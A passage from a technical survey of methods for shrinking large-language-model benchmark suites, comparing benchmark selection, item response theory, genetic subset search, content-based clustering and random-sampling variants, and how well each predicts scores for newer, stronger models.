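On MMLU, choosing five subjects at random works almost as well as the best selection rule, because nearly any five capture a model's general strength. On the BenchPress matrix, no rule was significantly better than a random choice, because too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate correlations reliably. The estimated correlations implied an $R^2$ of 0.756 for the five benchmarks chosen for explained variance, but the $R^2$ on models left out of the selection was −0.085.

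This conflicts with Zeng and Papailiopoulos's finding that their probes clearly beat random ones. Smola used a smaller version of the matrix and a different predictor, and measured squared error, which gives large misses more weight than a median does. But the most important difference is probably that Smola tested the chosen benchmarks on models that weren't used to choose them. Until someone tests the five BenchPress probes that way, there is little reason to prefer them to another varied set that costs about as much to run.

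When scores are scarce, another option is to choose benchmarks by their content. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) describes each dataset by features such as its size and the shape of its data. One of its methods repeatedly adds the dataset least like those already chosen. From 112 datasets for classifying time series, its best method chose five that ranked models almost as the full collection did, with a Spearman's rho of 0.95. But datasets that look different don't always rank models differently. Among 30 datasets for recommender systems, the gain over a random choice was small and usually not significant.

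### Costs and later models

Smola also adapts facility location to a limit on the total number of questions by dividing each benchmark's gain by its number of questions. With 1% of MMLU's questions, which is enough for one small subject, this gives an $R^2$ of 0.836. Choosing by gain alone until the limit is reached gives 0.373, worse than the 0.707 from choosing at random. A similar change to the physical-AI rule would almost certainly exclude MindCube, which adds only 0.14 to the total value.

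Smola chose benchmarks using models from before a cutoff date, then predicted the scores of newer models. With five benchmarks, facility location did best on two leaderboards and close to best on a third, while mutual information did worse on all three. On a fourth, from Epoch AI, new models scored far above old ones, and explained variance was significantly better than facility location at the two latest cutoffs. So the two coverage rules, facility location and explained variance, seem to keep working for later models, but it isn't clear which is safer when models improve quickly.

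### Reducing benchmarks and questions together

Ok, Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, shrink a suite of 43 benchmarks for models that handle images and text. They use the results of 30 models and work in four stages:

1. *Cleaning.* They remove questions that every model gets right and questions that models can usually answer without seeing the image.
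2. *One benchmark per category.* They sort the benchmarks into 18 categories, such as chart understanding, and keep the one in each category that correlates best with the category's average. If the match is weak, they add questions from the others.
3. *Fewer questions.* Within each category, they keep about 5% of the questions, mainly ones on which models differ.
4. *Fewer categories.* They try every set of five categories and keep the one that best reproduces the ranking from all 18.

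| Result | Questions left | Rank correlation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 386,324 | | |
| After cleaning | 270,408 | Not given | |
| One benchmark per category | 222,376 | 0.951 (median) | Average of each category |
| Fewer questions | 11,498 | 0.925 (mean) | All questions in each category, on models not used to choose them |
| Five categories | 9,377 | 0.988 | All 18 shortened categories |
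| Whole process | 9,377 | 0.959 | All 43 cleaned benchmarks |

Each stage's correlation is measured against a different reference, so high correlations in the separate stages don't guarantee a high one for the whole process. Ok and colleagues calculated the 0.959 on the same 30 models they used to build the set. When they repeated the last three stages with 15 models and ranked the other 15, the average correlation over 20 random splits was 0.892. Without reducing the number of questions, it was 0.901, so most of the loss came from dropping benchmarks and categories.

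Dropping categories in the last stage also removed few questions, so that stage is a poor choice for anyone who wants a profile as well as a ranking. The five remaining categories are academic knowledge, charts, hallucination, visual reasoning, and web pages and user interfaces. The thirteen dropped categories had only 2,121 questions in total after the third stage. Keeping them would have made the final set 23% larger, but still only 3% of the original size.

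Ok and colleagues tested whether five benchmarks chosen using older models would still rank models well as newer ones were added. They used the 14 benchmarks that their suite shares with the OpenVLM leaderboard, chose five based on the 132 oldest models, and then added newer models for a total of 203. The rank correlation between the five and all 14 stayed at about 0.99, almost as high as for the best possible five.

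This test is easier than it seems. Scores from two-thirds of the 203 models were also used to choose the five benchmarks, and those five are among the 14 they are compared with. If every pair of the 14 correlated at 0.7, the average of any five would correlate at 0.97 with the average of all 14. The test also covers only the choice of whole benchmarks, not the 9,377 questions.

The third stage tends to remove questions that almost every current model gets wrong, although these may be the ones that distinguish future models from each other. Ok and colleagues therefore released a second set of 1,653 questions that are hard for all current model families. They haven't tested whether this set will distinguish later models.

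### What a predicted score can't show

A predicted score reflects how models with similar results on other benchmarks usually perform. Two models with identical scores on the benchmarks someone runs will therefore get identical predicted scores on all the others, even if one of them had special training in an ability those benchmarks don't test.

In the *Pelican-VL 1.0* tests, for example, Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct did about as well as the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B on eight benchmarks but had near-zero scores on pointing. A prediction from those eight benchmarks would probably have put the two models close together on pointing. Only a pointing test could have revealed the near-zero scores, whatever caused them.

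When Smola left a whole group of benchmarks out of the selection, such as one type of text-embedding task, the chosen benchmarks predicted that group no better than a random set did. An ability missing from the score matrix altogether is even harder to predict, because there are no past scores to estimate how it relates to anything else.

Skipping a benchmark also makes later predictions of its scores less reliable. BenchPress predicted scores for the newest third of its models better when it learned from the middle third than from the oldest, so it needs recent scores, which a benchmark that nobody runs can't provide. Developers may also train for the few benchmarks that everyone runs, which would weaken the old correlations between benchmarks. Smola suggests making some benchmarks mandatory and occasionally running the full suite. The mandatory list should probably include safety tests,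 since the safety suite in the BenchPress matrix had the weakest link to any other benchmark.

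## How can single questions be chosen across benchmarks?

Choosing individual questions can shrink a suite much further than dropping whole benchmarks, while still keeping a few questions from each one. Dropping whole benchmarks removes few questions if the largest one stays.

The survey by Ling, Lin and colleagues groups methods for choosing questions by the information they use. Some use earlier models' answers to each question, some use only the question's content, and some start with a quick check of the model under test. *Adaptive* methods choose each new question based on the model's answers so far, as some computerised exams for people do. They can reach the same precision with fewer questions, but different models get different tests, and the questions can't all be asked at once.

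### Item response theory

Many methods that use earlier answers are based on *item response theory*, a statistical model from human testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each item's properties from a table of answers. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applies it to language models and cites a 1968 book by Frederic Lord, Melvin Novick and Allan Birnbaum.

In the two-parameter version, each item has a difficulty $b$ and a *discrimination* $a$, which is how sharply the item separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. A model with ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability

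$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Ability and difficulty share a scale on which the average model is usually at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose an item has difficulty $b = 0$ and discrimination $a = 1.5$. A model with ability $\theta = 1$ gets it right with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$, and a model with $\theta = -1$ with probability 0.18. If $a$ were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38, so the item would be much less useful for telling which model is better.

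The *information* in an item measures how much one answer narrows down a model's ability:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P).$$

For a model with $\theta = 0$, the item with $a = 1.5$ has information of 0.56 and the one with $a = 0.5$ has 0.06, so one answer to the first gives as much information as nine answers to the second. But a model with $\theta = 3$ would get the first item right 99% of the time, and the item's information would fall to 0.02. So the best items for ranking today's average models can be nearly useless for a much stronger one.

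### Rebuilding six benchmarks from 3% of their items

*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to answers from more than 5,000 language models on 28,632 items from six benchmarks: ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. It kept the most informative items, less than 3% of the total.

A new model's ability on each benchmark is estimated from its answers to the kept items. A smooth curve, fitted to earlier models, then converts these estimates into predictions of its scores on the full benchmarks. The root mean square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) was 1.24 percentage points for a single benchmark and 0.58 for the total score. The total is more accurate because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. If the six errors were equal in size and unrelated, averaging them would reduce the error to about 0.51 points.

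A single common factor in the shortened test had a Spearman's rho of 0.94 with the total score. The six benchmarks therefore share a lot of information, at least for a pool of models this varied.

The six benchmarks made up the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and Hugging Face replaced all of them in 2024, so the selected items are now mainly of historical interest. But the method is still in use. Ling, Lin and colleagues list work from 2026 that uses item response theory to choose tasks for coding agents.

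The main obstacle to using it on a new benchmark is the amount of data required. Running 5,000 models on 28,632 items produces over 140 million answers, which the leaderboard had already collected. *Learning More from Less* (2026) notes that estimates of an item's properties become unstable when few earlier models are available. Kipnis and colleagues warn that even 300 models are probably too few for this kind of fit, and *Scales++* repeats the warning.

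### Searching for the best subset

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, search for a good set of items directly. Their method, EssenceBench, works on one benchmark at a time:

1. *Filtering.* It goes through the items in order and drops any item whose text is too similar to an earlier one. It also drops an item if almost the same models get it right as an earlier one.
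2. *Genetic search.* It starts with many random subsets of the required size. For each subset, it fits a curve that predicts a model's full score from its score on the subset, and measures the error on other models. It then combines pairs of good subsets by taking each item's status, in or out, from one parent or the other, and makes a few random changes. Over many generations, the subsets with the smallest errors survive.
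3. *Refinement.* It estimates how much each item contributes to the best subsets, and forms one group of high contributors, one of low contributors and one of random items. It searches each group separately, keeps the group that gives the smallest error, and repeats the process.

The two filters catch different kinds of repetition. In one pair from GSM8K, both questions are about the sizes of the same three people's lockers, with the known and unknown quantities reversed. In another pair, one question is about silver and gold pesos and the other is about points on a history test. These questions have little wording in common, but earlier models did similarly on both, perhaps because each requires several steps of arithmetic.

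The table gives the root mean square error in percentage points. Every method converts subset scores into full scores with the same kind of curve.

| Benchmark | Items kept | Random | *metabench* method | EssenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50 | 3.69 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| GSM8K | 500 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| HellaSwag | 50 | 2.57 | 2.43 | 2.26 |
| HellaSwag | 500 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| MMLU | 50 | 3.50 | 2.43 | 2.41 |
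| MMLU | 500 | 1.17 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

EssenceBench has the lowest error in every row, but random items have nearly as low an error in some. On HellaSwag, its full search lowers the error by only 0.3 points compared with 50 random items.

The abstract overstates how well the method preserves rankings. It claims that 50 of HellaSwag's 10,000 items keep 95% of models within 5% of their true rank, which would be 20 places in a list of 400 models. In the detailed results, those 50 items keep 74% of models within 5% and 95% within 10%. With 400 items, all models are within 5%.

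Wang and colleagues also tested EssenceBench only on models from the same pool as those they built it with. They sorted the pool by score and held out a tenth of each band for testing, so every test model scored close to some of the models used to build it. This is the easiest setting for a method that learns from earlier answers.

### Choosing items by their content

For a new benchmark with no earlier answers, a method can use only the questions. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, shortened a set of 109,043 questions about mobile-network standards this way. They trained a small language model on other questions from the field and used it to turn each test question into an embedding. They grouped the embeddings into 100 clusters, divided each cluster into five bands by distance from its centre, and kept 10% of each band. Sampling from every band keeps unusual questions in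 the shortened set as well as typical ones.

On the five models tested, accuracy on the shortened set differed from full accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. The differences for the paper's "baseline sampling" were several times larger, up to 6.4 points. The paper calls this baseline random in one place but elsewhere says it uses embeddings from the untrained model. It can't have been a simple random sample, because about 10,900 random questions would give a standard error of only 0.4 points, making a 6.4-point difference almost impossible. A random tenth of the questions would typically have differed by about 0.35 points, half as much as the new method, so the experiment doesn't show that clustering helps.

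*Scales++* tested content-based selection more carefully. GPT-4o rates each item on 16 of Zhou and colleagues' demand scales, and the method clusters items with similar ratings. Like A2Eval, it keeps the item nearest the centre of each cluster, but it weights that item by the cluster's size. It also uses the ratings to predict a model's performance on the omitted items, and combines this prediction with the weighted score from the kept items.

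The researchers tested this on the 95 newest of 395 models, using the same six benchmarks as Kipnis and colleagues. They gave the results of the other 300 models to a rival method that combines item response theory with clustering. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Share of items kept | Random | Item response theory and clustering | *Scales++* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
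| 0.5% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Careful selection helps when the set is tiny. With 0.25% of the items (about 72), *Scales++* beats random sampling by one point. But doubling the number of random items reduces the error more than switching to *Scales++* does, and at 2% the two methods perform equally well.

Results were better on Humanity's Last Exam, for which the researchers had no public record of earlier answers to each question. With 1% of the questions, the average error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random sampling. This test used only six models, but they were strong and recent, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

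The ratings also take 16 GPT-4o calls per item, so rating all 28,659 items takes as many calls as running 16 models on the full set. A faster version trains a small network to imitate the ratings and finishes in under 20 minutes, with similar errors.

### What happens with stronger models

People usually want to test a new model because it may be better than the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested whether methods built on earlier models still work when the new model is better. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. Each method estimated a new model's score on the whole benchmark from its results on only 50 items.

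In the first test, a random three-quarters of the models served as the earlier models and the rest as the new ones. In the second, the earlier models were the worst 50% and the new ones were the best 30%. The researchers repeated each test 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger |
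|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory and clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

In the first test, a regression on 50 randomly chosen items beat most of the methods that choose items carefully. The regression predicts a model's full score from its answers to those items, using weights learned from the earlier models. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets added little, so most of the gain came from the prediction, not the choice of items.

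The same regression did very badly on stronger models. One reason is that regression pulls its predictions towards the average of the models it has seen. Suppose the earlier models average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance in a sample of 50 items adds a standard deviation of about 7 points. The best linear prediction then keeps only

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+7^2} \approx 0.67$$

of a new model's distance from 40%. For models like the earlier ones, this helps, since an extreme result on 50 items is often partly luck. But a new model whose true score is 80% would get a prediction of about 67%.

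This can't be the whole explanation, because the pull should weaken as the sample grows. With 200 items, the regression still missed by 11.1 points, while a plain average missed by 2.0. On the smallest benchmarks, the regression had to learn 200 weights from only about 42 earlier models, so it may also have learned patterns that hold only among weak models.

The only method that beat the plain average on stronger models was *augmented inverse propensity weighting*, or AIPW. It uses the earlier models to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. For each new model, it learns to predict the results on single items from the earlier models' results on them. If $n$ of the $N$ items are in the sample, the estimate is

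$$\hat s = \bar s_{\text{tested}} + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\bar p_{\text{untested}} - \bar p_{\text{tested}}\right),$$

where $\bar s_{\text{tested}}$ is the model's actual average on the sample and the two $\bar p$ terms are its predicted averages on the untested and tested items.

For example, a model might get 60% on a sample of 50 items out of 1,000. The predictions average 55% for those 50 items and 50% for the others, which suggests the sample was easier than the rest. The estimate is 60 − 0.95 × 5, or about 55%. If the predictions are useless and give the same value for every item, the correction is zero and the estimate is the plain average of the sample.

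AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the second test, but only modestly. With 50 items, it reduced the average error from 4.6 to 4.0 points, and with 200 items both methods had an average error of 2.0. Testing 100 random items instead of 50 would have reduced the error more, to 3.1. *BayesAME* (Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) has since added a Bayesian version of AIPW that does at least as well as the original.

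Learning from past answers can save a lot of testing when the new model is a minor variation on earlier ones, as during training. In the first test, three of the learned methods had a lower average error with 50 items than the 3.3 points that random sampling had with 100. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt write that random sampling with twice the items beats every other method even when the new models resemble the earlier ones, but their averages don't quite support this.

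The second test is also harsher than most real cases. It leaves out the middle fifth of the models, so every new model is clearly better than any used to fit the method, whereas a developer would normally include the best existing models. But *Scales++* ran a more realistic test that held out only the newest models, and item response theory still did worse than random sampling at every subset size above 0.25%. Few papers focus on such tests. For example, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) mainly tests new models that resemble the earlier ones and covers unfamiliar model families only in an appendix.

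### Avoiding bad random samples

Random sampling is hard to beat, so a natural next step is to improve it slightly. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Almost Enough?* that most random subsets give small errors but a few give very large ones. The subsets with large errors happen to be too easy or too hard. Models tend to get the same items right, so an easy subset raises all their scores together.

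If $k$ items come from a very large benchmark, the typical size of this common shift across $M$ models is

$$s \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a model's results on single items and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' results. With 50 items, models that get about half of them right, and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the typical shift is 3.9 points for 100 models. It would be nearly the same for a million, because adding models doesn't remove what they have in common. If the models' results were unrelated, the shift for 100 models would be only 0.7 points.

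Their method, BestRand, uses a few models as *probes* to find a subset of average difficulty:

1. Draw a random pool of items, four times as large as the final set, and run five probe models on it.
2. Calculate each probe's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of the final size from the pool, and calculate the probes' average scores on each.
4. Keep the subset on which the probes' averages are closest to their averages on the pool, and run all other models on it.

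The third step needs no new answers, so trying 128 subsets costs almost nothing more than trying one.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues tested BestRand on 44 text, 16 multimodal and 10 agent benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the items. BestRand reduced the average error from 3.47 to 2.92 points on text benchmarks, from 3.24 to 2.87 on multimodal benchmarks and from 6.14 to 5.43 on agent benchmarks. It was about half as likely to produce unusually large errors as random sampling and two clustering methods, taken together.

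Over all 70 benchmarks, BestRand's error was about 14% lower than that of plain random sampling. When the samples are small, random sampling would need about 35% more items to match it. BestRand's probes have to answer 20 times as many items as the final set contains. Unless those answers already exist, the method therefore reduces the total number of answers needed only after about 57 models have been tested, by this estimate, and the saving grows with each model after that.

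The comparison with rival methods is less convincing, because each of them also had only five earlier models to learn from. *SparseEval* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports low errors for its method, but in this comparison the method's two versions had average errors of 12 to 23 points. When Ling, Zhong and colleagues gave the rivals hundreds or thousands of earlier models, the best rival method did about as well as BestRand.

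BestRand kept its advantage on newer models, with an error of 1.73 points compared with 2.01 for random sampling. In the test that went from low-scoring models to high-scoring ones, the errors were 1.74 and 2.02. Every method that learned from past answers did worse than random sampling in these tests. This agrees with Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's findings, though a shortage of earlier models may partly explain the result here.

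The common shift changes the models' scores but not their order, so BestRand is most useful for comparing a new model's result with published scores on the full benchmark. When all the models have run the same subset, an ordinary random sample compares them better than its average error suggests.

### Compressing or rebalancing

All these methods treat the result on the full set as correct. Ling, Lin and colleagues distinguish this kind of compression from *repair*, which changes what a benchmark measures. If the full set gives too much weight to one ability, a good compressed version will do the same.

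MMLU supplies 49% of the 28,659 items in the six old leaderboard benchmarks, and HellaSwag supplies 35%. GSM8K, the only mathematics benchmark among them, supplies 4.6%. A random set of 72 items would contain about 60 from MMLU and HellaSwag but about three from GSM8K. A model that improves by 20 points on GSM8K gains only 0.9 points in the pooled score, so a subset can reproduce that score closely while hardly testing mathematics.

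Rebuilding each benchmark's score separately, as Kipnis and colleagues do, avoids the effect of benchmark size. GSM8K then has one-sixth of the weight in the total, and the same improvement raises the total by 3.3 points. But that weight also depends on which benchmarks happened to be on the leaderboard.

Removing near-duplicates doesn't solve the problem either. EssenceBench drops repeated questions first, but then searches for the subset that best predicts accuracy on the original benchmark, where every repeat still counts. If 30 versions of one question make up a tenth of a benchmark, the best subset is one whose predictions give that question a tenth of the weight.

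Sampling by capability starts from the opposite end. Someone first decides how many items each ability should have and only then chooses the items, as A2Eval does with up to 500 per ability. Suppose a pool of 100,000 items covers five abilities, with shares of 60%, 20%, 10%, 8% and 2%, and there is room for 1,000 items. A proportional sample would include only 20 items for the rarest ability, while a balanced one would include 200. For a model that gets 60% right on every ability, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

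| Sample | Score weighted like the pool | Score with equal weights | Rarest ability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.5 | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| 200 items per ability | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The balanced sample can still estimate the pool's score if each ability is given its original weight, though the error is somewhat larger. The proportional sample is much worse at measuring individual abilities, because 20 items are too few to measure one. A balanced sample can therefore be used for both purposes, provided the ability labels are accurate and the items within each ability are chosen at random.

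A team could also combine the two approaches by deciding on 200 items per ability, then using BestRand within each ability to avoid a set that is too easy or too hard. Random sampling within each ability would be the baseline to beat.

A compressed set is good if it reproduces the old scores, including those of new models. But a rebalanced set may change the ranking on purpose, so agreement with the old ranking can't show that it is better. Ling, Lin and colleagues say that anyone who repairs a benchmark has to validate the result as a new benchmark.
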